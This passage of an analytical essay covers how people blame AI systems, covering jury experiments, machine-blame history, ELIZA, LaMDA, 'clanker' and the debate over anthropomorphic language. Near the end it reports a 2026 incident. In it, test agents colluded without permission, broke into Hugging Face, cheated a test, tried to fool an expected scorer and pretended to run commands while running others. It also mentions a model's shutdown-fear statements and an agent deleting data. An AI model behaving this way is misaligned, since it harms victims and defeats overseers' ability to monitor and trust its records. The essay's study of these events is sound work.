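The AI in the third row wants power and works out for itself that money would help it get more. This is a much more human motive than the AI in the second row has, but once the AI had chosen the crime, having its own ambition made no measurable difference to how much people blamed it. The swapped roles show that people still hold humans to a higher standard. A human who chose to hack got 94, while an AI that made the same choice got 74.

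The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored tests showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run any. Participants thought the company was a major cause of the theft, although it was the furthest removed from it. Adding the company lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People can therefore hold an AI and its developer responsible at the same time, at least when someone tells them what the developer did wrong, which the public may not know after a real incident.

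In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing as before. This suggests that describing a machine in more detail can make people more lenient towards the person who used it, even when the description makes the machine sound more mechanical.

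Carro and Lagnado recruited participants separately for each experiment, which weakens the comparison. Those in the fifth experiment were on average about eight years older than those in the second, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison involving the developer has the same weakness.

### Jurors and an AI that cannot pay

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, looked at what happens to an AI's share of the blame when somebody else has to pay for it. In November 2026 they reported a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans with university degrees acted as jurors. Each read two of four stories:

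- a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping;
- a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI;
- an editor gives an unpublished manuscript to an AI, which leaks it;
- an AI agent deletes a business's data.

The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that supplied the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

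Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Jurors did this much more often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. The AI received some fault in 40 per cent of verdicts on the manuscript and 37 per cent on the lost data, but only 16 per cent on the kidnapping and 10 per cent on the diet.

Some jurors treated the AI's fault as partly the company's. One gave the AI 20 per cent of the blame for the leaked manuscript and explained that it was up to the deployer to teach it better. But another gave the AI agent 65 per cent of the blame for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately, which is what critics of this language fear.

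Three jurors happened to start with the same verdict on the manuscript, so their second verdicts show where the AI's share can go:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First verdict of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second verdict | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second verdict | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second verdict | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the deployer's from 40% to about 47%. Juror C gave the victim and the user larger shares than Juror B did, and reduced the deployer's to less than its original 40%.

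Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the deployer should absorb that whole share, as an employer answers for an employee, then blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). Juror B's verdict also counts as leakage by this standard, although B only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. If proportional scaling is the standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent). The extra fault went to the victim alone in 10 of these, the user alone in 13, and both in 3.

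The lower figure is more informative, because it counts only jurors who favoured the deployer when they revised their verdicts. It still matters to a victim who receives less compensation as a result. But neither figure shows that blaming the AI caused the deployer to pay less. Testing that would have required a second group of jurors who divided the fault among the three legal persons from the start, without considering the AI. Those jurors might have reached the same verdicts as juror C.

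In the last part of the experiment, most of the jurors learned about a legal rule that set a threshold, so that a small change in percentages could decide whether the victim received a large sum or nothing. A calculator on the screen showed them the effect. They changed their percentages enough to cross that threshold in only 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard of the rule. The Harrow jurors had used a deodand to try to make a railway company pay, but they had seen the bodies and sat through the evidence, so they had more reason to bend a rule than people filling in an online survey.

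### Fault without a mind

At the end of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked the jurors how much mind they saw in AI. Two questions were about agency (planning and self-control) and two were about experience (pain and pleasure). If people blame machines because they see minds in them, the jurors who saw the most mind should have assigned the most fault to the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues found hardly any such pattern. They used Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Rho was 0.12 for agency (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26), and both intervals include zero. A rho of 0.12 means that one ranking accounts for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

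Two-thirds of the participants rated AI at zero for both pain and pleasure, and about a third of the jurors gave the AI some fault. Most of the jurors who faulted the AI probably thought that AI feels nothing, because rho would have been far higher than 0.11 if most of them had thought it can feel something.

This result rests on four questions, and answers to the two about agency were not very consistent. Their reliability was 0.60, which means that roughly 40 per cent of the variation in the scores was noise, and noise makes any relationship look weaker than it is. The usual correction, dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, raises it from 0.12 to about 0.15, which is still weak. The same correction raises the top of the confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.32, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Noise in the fault ratings could also be lowering the correlation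 a little.

The experience questions were much more reliable, at 0.92, but two-thirds of the answers were zero, which left little variation to relate to fault.

A more serious problem is that the questions were about the AI systems jurors used in their daily lives, not the ones in the stories. Someone may consider a chatbot a glorified search engine and still think an agent that deletes a company's files has made a decision. One juror did justify giving the AI some fault by saying it had some latitude, and added "autonomy?" in brackets.

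The instructions also discouraged jurors from thinking about minds. Nguyen and colleagues trained them to look for "legally relevant fault", which required a lack of reasonable care, a causal link and foreseeable harm. Jurors were told that foreseeability depends on what a reasonable observer could foresee, not on what the parties knew. This standard is closer to liability than to blame. A juror who followed the instructions could find an AI at fault in the way one might find a brake at fault.

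The experiment therefore counts against one version of the assumption, that the people who blame machines are mainly those who generally see minds in them. It provides much less evidence about whether people blame a particular machine because of what they think it knew or decided. Other evidence suggests that they do. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot much more when they read that it knew about the pollution. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people who saw more mind in a system also held it more responsible. Carro and Lagnado cite 2024 research by Joo, which found that seeing a mind in an AI increased blame for the AI and reduced blame for the human involved. Joo's finding is very close to what critics of this language predict.

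The most plausible reading is that people can fault a machine without seeing a mind in it, but fault it more if they learn it knew what it was doing or chose to do it. If so, discouraging people from thinking AI has feelings would do little to change whom they hold responsible. It would matter more how news reports and companies describe what a system knew and who made the decision.

### Whether wording moves the blame

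Small changes in grammar can affect how people judge an accident, even when no machine is involved. In 2010 Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky published an experiment about a woman who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. Some students read that she had ignited a napkin, and others that the napkin had ignited. Those who read the first version blamed her more and wanted her to pay about a third more in damages. Readers didn't have to imagine that the napkin had a mind for the wording to affect their judgment. The second wording also left out the woman, which may have mattered more than making the napkin the subject.

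Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor ran a similar experiment on AI in 2025. Their participants read about "Dr. AI", a system that had given dangerous health advice. One version described the AI as acting, and the other described it as an instrument that people used. Participants with little experience of AI held it more responsible when they read the first version (p = 0.032), while the wording made no clear difference to experienced users. This is direct evidence that wording can affect how much responsibility people assign to an AI, but the effect was not strong and appeared in only part of the sample. It also does not settle whether the wording shifts blame away from the company, because participants rated the company separately and could hold both fully responsible.

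People may blame a machine and still expect its maker to pay. In 2018 Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti gave participants stories based on real AI failures. According to Nguyen and colleagues, when a story described a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly but did not think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Gabriel Lima and others asked who should pay for harm that machines cause. Participants held both developers and users responsible, and expected the developers to pay more.

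## Machines treated as culprits and as minds, 1811 to 2026

In March 1811 knitters near Nottingham began breaking into workshops and smashing stocking frames, the machines on which they made hosiery. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who almost certainly never existed. Their quarrel was with employers who cut pay rates and sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from wide pieces of knitted cloth. They often spared the frames of employers who paid properly, and English knitters had already worked on such frames for two centuries. The Luddites are therefore not a good example of people blaming an object, though they are now remembered as workers who hated machines.

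In a 1952 essay, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called frame-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, and knitters scattered across small workshops could hardly organise a strike. But frames were expensive, so an employer who feared losing them might agree to terms. Frame-breaking is poor evidence that anyone blamed the frames, because the knitters' economic motive explains it well enough.

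Hobsbawm's account is less complete for Yorkshire, where the Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They attacked new shearing frames that really could replace them. Even so, they knew which people were responsible for the machines. They called their sledgehammers "Enoch", after Enoch Taylor, whose firm made both the hammers and the shearing frames, and in April 1812 some of them shot and killed a mill owner.

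Their name has since become an insult. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) quotes David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, dismissing the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". He treated a forecast about employment as a fear of machines, much as later generations treated the knitters' complaint about pay.

### Deaths in robot factories

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The automated system that normally retrieved them was not working properly. One of its transfer vehicles, which weighed a ton, hit him from behind and killed him. His family sued the manufacturer, Litton Industries, over the system's lack of safety devices, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million. One newspaper described Williams in its headline as "killed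 by robot", but reported the award in the same headline. Litton went to court to recover money from Ford.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died on 4 July 1981. He had climbed over a safety fence to work on a robot, and its arm pushed him against another machine. Opening the gate in the fence would have cut the power. When the death became public that December, newspapers abroad wrote about a "killer robot" and often called Urada the first person killed by one, overlooking Williams. They also reported that he had climbed the fence and that his colleagues did not know how to stop the machine. Information about who, if anyone, compensated his family is harder to find.

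After a robot crushed a 22-year-old contractor at a Volkswagen plant near Kassel, Germany, in 2015, a company spokesman said early findings suggested human error rather than a fault in the robot. Manufacturers and employers have to answer for their machines, so they often benefit more from blaming a careless worker than a malicious robot. Robert Gerodonis made the same argument in 1299, when he got his horse back by blaming the servant who had drowned.

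Szollosy (2017), in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, argues that newspapers and films present robots as monsters because people project onto them their anxieties about science and reason, as they did earlier with Frankenstein's creature. Projection is difficult to test. But in the Williams case the jury found against Litton despite frightening headlines, which counts against the idea that talk of a killer machine lets its maker escape liability.

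### ELIZA and LaMDA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that carried on typed conversations. It searched each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a template. For example, if someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program could take the word between "you" and "me" and print "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase or went back to something the person had typed earlier. The best-known set of templates imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going without knowing much about the world.

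Weizenbaum wrote at the time that once someone explains how such a program works, its "magic crumbles away". Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he was much less confident. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after typing a few lines to it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because people who keep a diary also want privacy and don't suppose that the diary understands them.

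He also worried about responsibility. He thought military planners in the Vietnam War had hidden behind computer output that nobody could question, and that people who regard technology as an independent force stop feeling responsible for what they do with it. This can happen even when nobody attributes a mind to the computer. Lukeš (2024) makes a similar distinction in an unfinished essay on the history of AI. He thinks naming a machine or chatting to it is mostly harmless, and that the real confusion comes from assuming it acts independently, which downplays the role of people. He argues that we can say an engine sputters and dies without drawing strange conclusions because we know how engines work.

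Technical knowledge does not always stop people from seeing a mind in a program. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. His job was to test it for offensive output. He published an edited transcript in which the model produced statements about its fear of being switched off, and he found it a lawyer. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July. The company said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his claim and found plenty of evidence against it.

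Most researchers who commented agreed with Google. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". The transcript was poor evidence, because Lemoine had asked the model whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A model trained to continue a conversation sensibly tends to go along with such a premise. Lemoine said his view rested on his religious beliefs.

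Lemoine attributed a mind to a machine, sympathized with it, and blamed Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's AI ethics team, argued that debating whether a model has feelings draws attention away from what companies do with such models. Their argument is a version of the claim about escaping responsibility, but it doesn't require anyone to blame the machine. They did not measure what the public noticed.

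By 2026 at least one large developer was taking seriously the possibility that its models could suffer. In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, to take effect on 12 November. The company said the rule covered only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, reads the rule as a sign that Anthropic believes Claude is conscious. He also quotes its co-founder Christopher Olah, who told the *New York Times* that he was "genuinely uncertain". A company can adopt such a rule as a precaution, so the rule is no better evidence of that belief than the forfeiture of a cart was evidence that people thought the cart had a mind.

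### Demons, genies and Loab

Some people who build or study AI describe it in occult terms. Chess, who compares AI to the dybbuk box, has collected examples. Elon Musk compared creating AI to summoning a demon, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it to creating a genie. In the early 2020s people passed around rumours that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, burned effigies and led chants at the company.

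These statements are of different kinds. Bostrom's genie is a metaphor for a system that may do something terrible by following badly worded instructions exactly. Musk's demon was also a metaphor, which he used in 2014 while calling for regulation. He came closer to stating a belief in October 2026, during the argument over Anthropic's new rule. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) reports that he wrote that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Even then, he credited AI with believing it is in pain, which may not be the same as being in pain.

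In 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson asked an image generator for the opposite of Marlon Brando, and then for the opposite of the resulting picture. The second request produced images of a sad woman with raw, red cheeks, whom Swanson named Loab. When Swanson combined these images with other pictures, the results were often gruesome. She wrote that Loab haunted the images, but in the same series of posts she attributed this to an "emergent statistical accident", so people could enjoy the ghost story without believing in a ghost.

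The best candidate for sincere belief in Chess's account comes from outside the industry. In 1990 Don Webb, a high priest of an occult group called the Temple of Set, wrote a ritual to summon a god of the internet. People were to perform it whenever they logged in to a new service, so that the network might become conscious.

Chess also quotes sceptics who think that companies talk about godlike machines to impress investors. People in the field have chosen words with funders in mind since it began. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal in which John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would appeal to funders and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The wish to impress funders explains why a company might prefer grand language, but it explains talk of demons less well. A frightening metaphor can help to sell a product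 and still describe a real risk. Chess does not identify anyone who escaped blame for a particular harm because of talk about demons.

### A mock slur for robots

"Clanker" has been a word for a robot since at least 1958, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Most people know it from *Star Wars*, where soldiers in a 2005 video game use it for enemy battle droids and a character in a 2008 episode of an animated series shouts, "OK, clankers. Eat lasers." Fans on Reddit turned it into a running joke around 2018.

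That joke already alluded to race. In Rolling Stone India's *How ‘Clanker’ Became the Internet’s New Favorite Slur* (2025), the linguist Adam Aleksic calls the fans' use "a clear analogy to the n-word". In one meme, a droid hands out a "c-word pass", a reference to the idea that a Black friend can give a white person permission to use the n-word.

The word "clanker" reached a much larger audience in the summer of 2025. Know Your Meme's *What's with all the 'Clanker' memes on TikTok?* dates its spread on TikTok to late June, after a video of someone shouting it at a delivery robot. Tan's *How 'clanker' became an anti-AI rallying cry* (2025) reports that such posts drew hundreds of millions of views within months. People also began using the word for chatbots and automated phone lines. One post about a clanker answering a customer service call got more than 200,000 likes.

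Much of this was ordinary irritation, and some was fear of unemployment. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) finds that most messages using the word reflected worries about AI taking entry-level office jobs. People who used the insult could still hold companies responsible. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona used it jokingly to promote a bill that would require businesses that had installed machines in their call centres to let callers speak to a human being.

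Then people began performing sketches set in a future where humans discriminate against robots. In one, which had over 7.7 million views by early August, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter brings home a robot boyfriend. He coughs "clanker" into his fist and shouts at the robot to stay away from her. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes it as one of many sketches that borrowed from the treatment of Black Americans and other minorities. In another popular video, set in 2085, a grandfather asks in a Southern drawl whether his granddaughter is "still dating that dirty clanker".

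Later sketches copied the segregation era more closely. The Daily Dot's *The way this could actually be our reality is terrifying* describes performers who refused to serve robots in restaurants, or who dressed as police officers and removed "clankers" from buses. Some named their robots "Rosa Sparks", after Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955, and "George Droid", after George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020.

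In August 2025 a Black creator stopped making such videos because commenters had started calling him variants of the word. This is the clearest case of what the critics fear, a slur for robots becoming a slur for people. But it involves only one creator and his commenters, who may well have been racist before they heard the word.

### Whether the joke rehearses racism

Critics of the sketches complain that people use the robot as an excuse for racism; they do not usually claim that anyone has wronged a robot. Salon's *Is “clanker” a slur?* quotes a social media user who thought the meme let white people "almost say slurs with plausible deniability". Moya Bailey, a professor at Northwestern University who studies race and gender in the media, told *Wired* that some performers had simply wanted to make racist jokes. A Black creator called the trend "stealth racism". He acknowledged that some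 Black creators had drawn on the same history, but objected to white performers dressing up as people from the slave-owning South.

Student Life's *Clanker* (2025), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, goes further and argues that casual use of the word normalizes hatred and prepares the way for more explicit insults. Other words in circulation make this easier to believe. "Wireback" and "tinskin" follow the pattern of slurs for Mexicans and Native Americans, and the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, though "clanker" itself simply comes from the noise a robot makes.

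A sketch about a bigoted grandfather can also make fun of bigots, and many viewers took it that way. Under one job-interview sketch, some commenters treated the parallel with racism as the point of the joke, while others joined in the abuse. The trend is therefore hard to judge from the scripts alone, because the same video could be satire to one viewer and practice in abuse to another.

Whether "clanker" counts as a slur depends on the definition. Axios' *Clankers* uses one from the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who reserved the term for words that disparage people for properties such as race, religion or gender. By that standard, "clanker" is derogatory but not a slur. *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, examines 20 press articles about such words. In 13 of them, the headline used "slur" without qualification, and the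 article then qualified the term. Eleven articles raised concerns about discrimination or bigotry, generally without settling them, and few quoted anyone from the groups affected.

Nicole Holliday, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that people tolerate insults aimed at the powerful more readily than insults aimed at the weak, and that those who use these words see humans as the side losing power. This may explain why the jokes felt acceptable, but it doesn't fit the sketches well, because in them people have the power to remove robots from buses.

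Ronacher (2026), a programmer who uses AI tools every day, defends the word "clanker" more fully in *Clanker*. He prefers it to "agent", which he thinks suggests someone with delegated authority who can take the blame. If a coding tool deletes your database, he argues, the fault is yours. He wants a word that sounds mechanical and reminds him that nobody is there. He also thinks that comparing insults to a machine with racism belittles racism, which human beings do to one another.

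That last point does not answer the main critics, who are worried about Black people, not the feelings of software. Ronacher acknowledges their concern, calling the segregation sketches horrible and saying he would give up the word if people came to associate it mainly with them. It is not obvious why he needs the word, since "program" and "tool" also sound mechanical and nobody has compared them to a racial slur.

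Aleksic thinks such words have the opposite effect to the one Ronacher wants, because to degrade something as people degrade a minority, you first have to imagine it as a sort of person. Each may be right about a different use of the words. Ronacher writes "clanker" where another programmer would write "agent", in sentences about who is responsible for a piece of code. The performers give the robot a job interview, a girlfriend and a seat on the bus, and their jokes only make sense if the audience treats it as someone.

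### Effects on attitudes to people

No published study seems to have tested whether saying or hearing "clanker" changes how people treat other people. Mütt analyses what journalists and Reddit users wrote about such words but makes no claim about their private attitudes. The closest research is on how people respond to robots in general, and its results are mixed.

Prejudice can pass from people to robots, as it does to pit bulls. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) compares YouTube comments on three humanlike robots, and reports more dehumanising comments about those made to look Black or Asian than about the one made to look white. The study had only one robot of each kind, so other differences between them may have affected the comments. Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, describes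 research in the United States, Japan and India in which participants tended to associate faceless AI systems with whiteness. If people do not already imagine AI as Black, the anti-Black meaning of the sketches came from the people who wrote and performed them.

Evidence that attitudes pass from robots back to people is more mixed. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports experiments by the researchers Kim and Ann McGill, in which participants who saw AI as socially and emotionally humanlike began to see people as more like machines. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* adds that these participants were more willing to accept harsh treatment of employees, such as invasive tracking. These findings give some support to Ronacher's wish for distance, although the researchers varied how human the robots seemed and did not ask anyone to insult the robots.

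By contrast, *‘Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship’ as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots* (2026) suggests that warmth towards a robot can extend to people. Friendly contact with a robot increased sympathy for robots, and in the second of two studies that sympathy was linked to better attitudes towards some human outgroups. Contempt might spread in the same way, but the effect on attitudes towards people was indirect and neither study tested contempt. Genetic Literacy Project's *Why do we feel fear or hatred toward robots?* (2023) summarises a survey of 659 high-school students in which those who were cynical about AI were not necessarily cynical about other people, which is a little evidence against such a spread.

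*Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* argues that robots can make the differences between human groups seem less important, and its experiments found less prejudice among people reminded of robot workers. But PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes three other experiments in which people who felt threatened by robots became more favourable to hierarchy and inequality. This effect was weaker when they thought society could manage robots well.

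## The 2026 dispute over describing AI agents and assigning their harms

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with one another without permission. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew the source. Once people learned of OpenAI's part, they began arguing over the phrase "going rogue". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, who thought the phrase amounted to saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model". He was making the claim about escaping blame, this time about a real harm and an identifiable company.

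### Patel's "civilizations"

The argument grew much louder at the end of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident in what he called plain English. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) described three "secret AI civilizations" that arose at OpenAI over three months, each from the remains of the last. Patel compared one agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. In his account, agents that found one another's messages "became giddy with excitement", and the one that had started the exchange was delighted by its "underground brotherhood".

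Some of Patel's vocabulary came from the agents. One agent's text included "OH MY GOD!", and he notes that "collective" was the agents' own term. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes "Sacrifice rational" from another log. Language models learn from human writing, so they can be expected to produce exclamations where people would, and these exclamations are not evidence that anything felt excited. But a reporter who cut "collective" for sounding too human would be leaving out a fact about what the agents wrote.

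Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprints the core of Seth's objection in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth says agents do not experience time, feel excitement or want things, and cannot die because they were never alive. He thinks Patel's wording distracts people from the lax testing that let the attack happen, makes them misunderstand why the agents did it, and encourages calls for AI rights.

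Patel's own essay partly counts against the point about distraction, because it gives the most human-like account of the incident but also lists many of OpenAI's failures. Patel writes that the company accidentally gave its models impossible tasks, failed to realise that the models were communicating, and "seems to have gotten lazy" about checking their answers. Readers may still have remembered the brotherhood better than these failures, but nobody seems to have measured this.

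Seth's alternative explanation has problems too. He writes that agents "do what their code tells them to do", as water runs down a slope. But no one programmed them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled out this kind of shortcut. The MIT economist Christian Catalini gives a better mechanical explanation: the agents were pursuing the kind of success that OpenAI had repeatedly trained them to achieve. Patel gives a similar explanation, reporting that OpenAI had trained the model to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, then gave it tasks that were impossible. They agree on much of the cause but disagree about whether "desperately wanted" is an acceptable description.

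Seth also lists very different kinds of words together. "Giddy" describes a feeling, and no one has shown that these systems have feelings. "Figured out" can simply mean that a system arrived at a method it did not have before, which an investigator can check in the logs. Seth's worry about AI rights applies mainly to words for feeling and dying, and has little bearing on "figured out" or "collaborated". He uses an active verb himself when he concedes that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things".

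Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor whom Marcus quotes, mocked the word "civilizations" and said that the agents had merely written text files to a shared drive. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it would also describe office workers keeping a shared rota. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya criticized the essay because he expected people to use it as an argument for shutting down open-source AI.

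Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, looked for a link between the words people used to describe AI and where they worked, and mostly did not find one. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide", while her colleague Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, insisted that the technology was a tool, but one of his researchers, who posts as "roon", thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. Hurley treats Anthropic as a partial exception, because its staff seemed to agree on using human terms. She relied on a handful of public posts rather than a survey.

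### Advice to journalists

In September the Associated Press told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Two months earlier the agency had published a story headlined *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), though "blamed" attributes that account to the company.

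By October the argument had reached the trade press and *The New York Times*, where the literary scholar Leif Weatherby wrote about it. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an advice column for Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli says journalists make the problem worse when they borrow the companies' human-like language. She thinks such language hides the fact that people designed these systems and their flaws.

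Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password to play a game. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment, she writes, because it was just a child with good pattern recognition and plenty of motivation. Her example is better evidence that "rogue" is melodramatic than that nothing acted, because a child who works out a password is fully an agent, with a mind and a plan. If the systems in July were like that child, the Associated Press guidance is wrong.

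Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, also calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait. He still takes the danger seriously, and worries that in another incident "the agents impersonated humans". Impersonating someone is at least as human an activity as going rogue, but his usage suggests a sensible distinction, which he may not have intended, between "impersonated", which describes what happened, and "rogue", which adds only a character and a motive.

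### Bender and Inie's replacements

The most developed method for avoiding such language appeared a few weeks before the attack. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) ask writers to notice when a word makes software sound human, find an alternative, and practise using it until it becomes a habit. They want descriptions to say what people build or use a system to do, and to credit actions to those people.

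They sort the wording to avoid into six groups: thinking, emotion, communication, agency, human roles, and names and pronouns. They suggest replacement wording for most of the groups.

| Kind of wording | Usual term | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Thinking | hallucination | undesirable output |
| Thinking | goal | success condition |
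| Communication | chatbot | conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Agency | AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They offer no replacements for emotional words, because they think there is nothing accurate to say about a computer's feelings. They point out that such words are easy to miss. Someone who says that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task, or that they had to "coax" an answer out of it, has already attributed emotions to it. Names are harder to avoid when a company gives its product a person's name, as Anthropic did with Claude.

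Some of these changes are clear improvements. Unlike "ChatGPT assisted students", "the students used ChatGPT" doesn't assume that the students got any help. Others lose information. A hallucination is a confident falsehood, whereas an undesirable output could also be an insult or a refusal. Bender and Inie's phrase for an AI agent includes a criticism, "unverified", and they say they like its "suitably gross acronym". They admit that their phrases can be clunky and ask readers for better ideas.

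The July attack is the hardest case for the method, which recommends wording that puts a human agent in charge. Students decide to use ChatGPT, but nobody at OpenAI decided to use its agents against Hugging Face. "OpenAI used its software to break into Hugging Face" follows the rule but implies that the company deliberately committed a crime. Bender and Inie would also allow a less active verb, as in "software under test at OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems". That sentence is true, but it could also describe one misconfigured program.

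### What the human verbs predict

Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, helped investigate the incident for METR and the safety group Redwood Research. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) uses human terms throughout without defending any particular vocabulary, and her findings are the best argument for some of those terms.

Before the investigation, Cotra assumed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but they already had a way to get them. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), she says that the agents had worked out this method and confirmed it within four hours of starting their main message board. They spent the next five days trying to hide the cheating from an automated checker, which they expected because a paper about the test described one. According to Patel, OpenAI's version of the test had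 no such checker. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scoring worked.

This is difficult to explain in Bender and Inie's terms. The real success condition was to submit the right answer, which the agents could already do. Any explanation of the next five days has to mention a condition that did not exist but that the agents wrote about as if it were real. People would ordinarily call this a false belief. A longer phrase, such as "an internal representation of a checker", could replace that term without changing the explanation.

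The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for this way of predicting a system, which treats it as having beliefs and goals. It doesn't require the system to be conscious. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. If someone asks why Stockfish made a move, "it is trying to protect its king" is a better answer than "it is multiplying numbers", and nobody who gives the first answer thinks Stockfish is worried.

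Goedecke goes further, arguing that treating agents as broadly human-like explains everything they did in July "out of the box". They worked together, some gave up their own chances for the group, a hierarchy of planners and workers emerged, and a few argued or refused to take part. He overstates his case. People both sacrifice themselves and refuse to, so a theory that agents are like people doesn't predict much about which they will do. The narrower claim, that these agents acted to fool a checker, is much stronger because it rules some behavior out. For example, it implies that they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known there was nothing to fool.

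Human terms can also lead to bad predictions. Patel writes about agents that died for their group. People generally resist dying, so an engineer who thought of this as death might expect volunteers to be rare. In Cotra's account, agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, often under pressure from other agents. Several volunteers ended their runs early. "Gave up its own score to help the others" is still a human description, but it better conveys how little reason an agent may have had to refuse.

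Flat wording seems most dangerous when it describes concealment. Cotra reports that about 7 per cent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained commands that an agent had pretended to run while running something else. A technician could truthfully call these discrepancies between logged and executed commands, but many readers would take that for a software fault, fix the logging and move on. "Pretended" makes it clear that the mismatch served a purpose, so an agent might try to get around a better log too. Cotra is careful to specify that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, although the same tricks would have affected records that people read.

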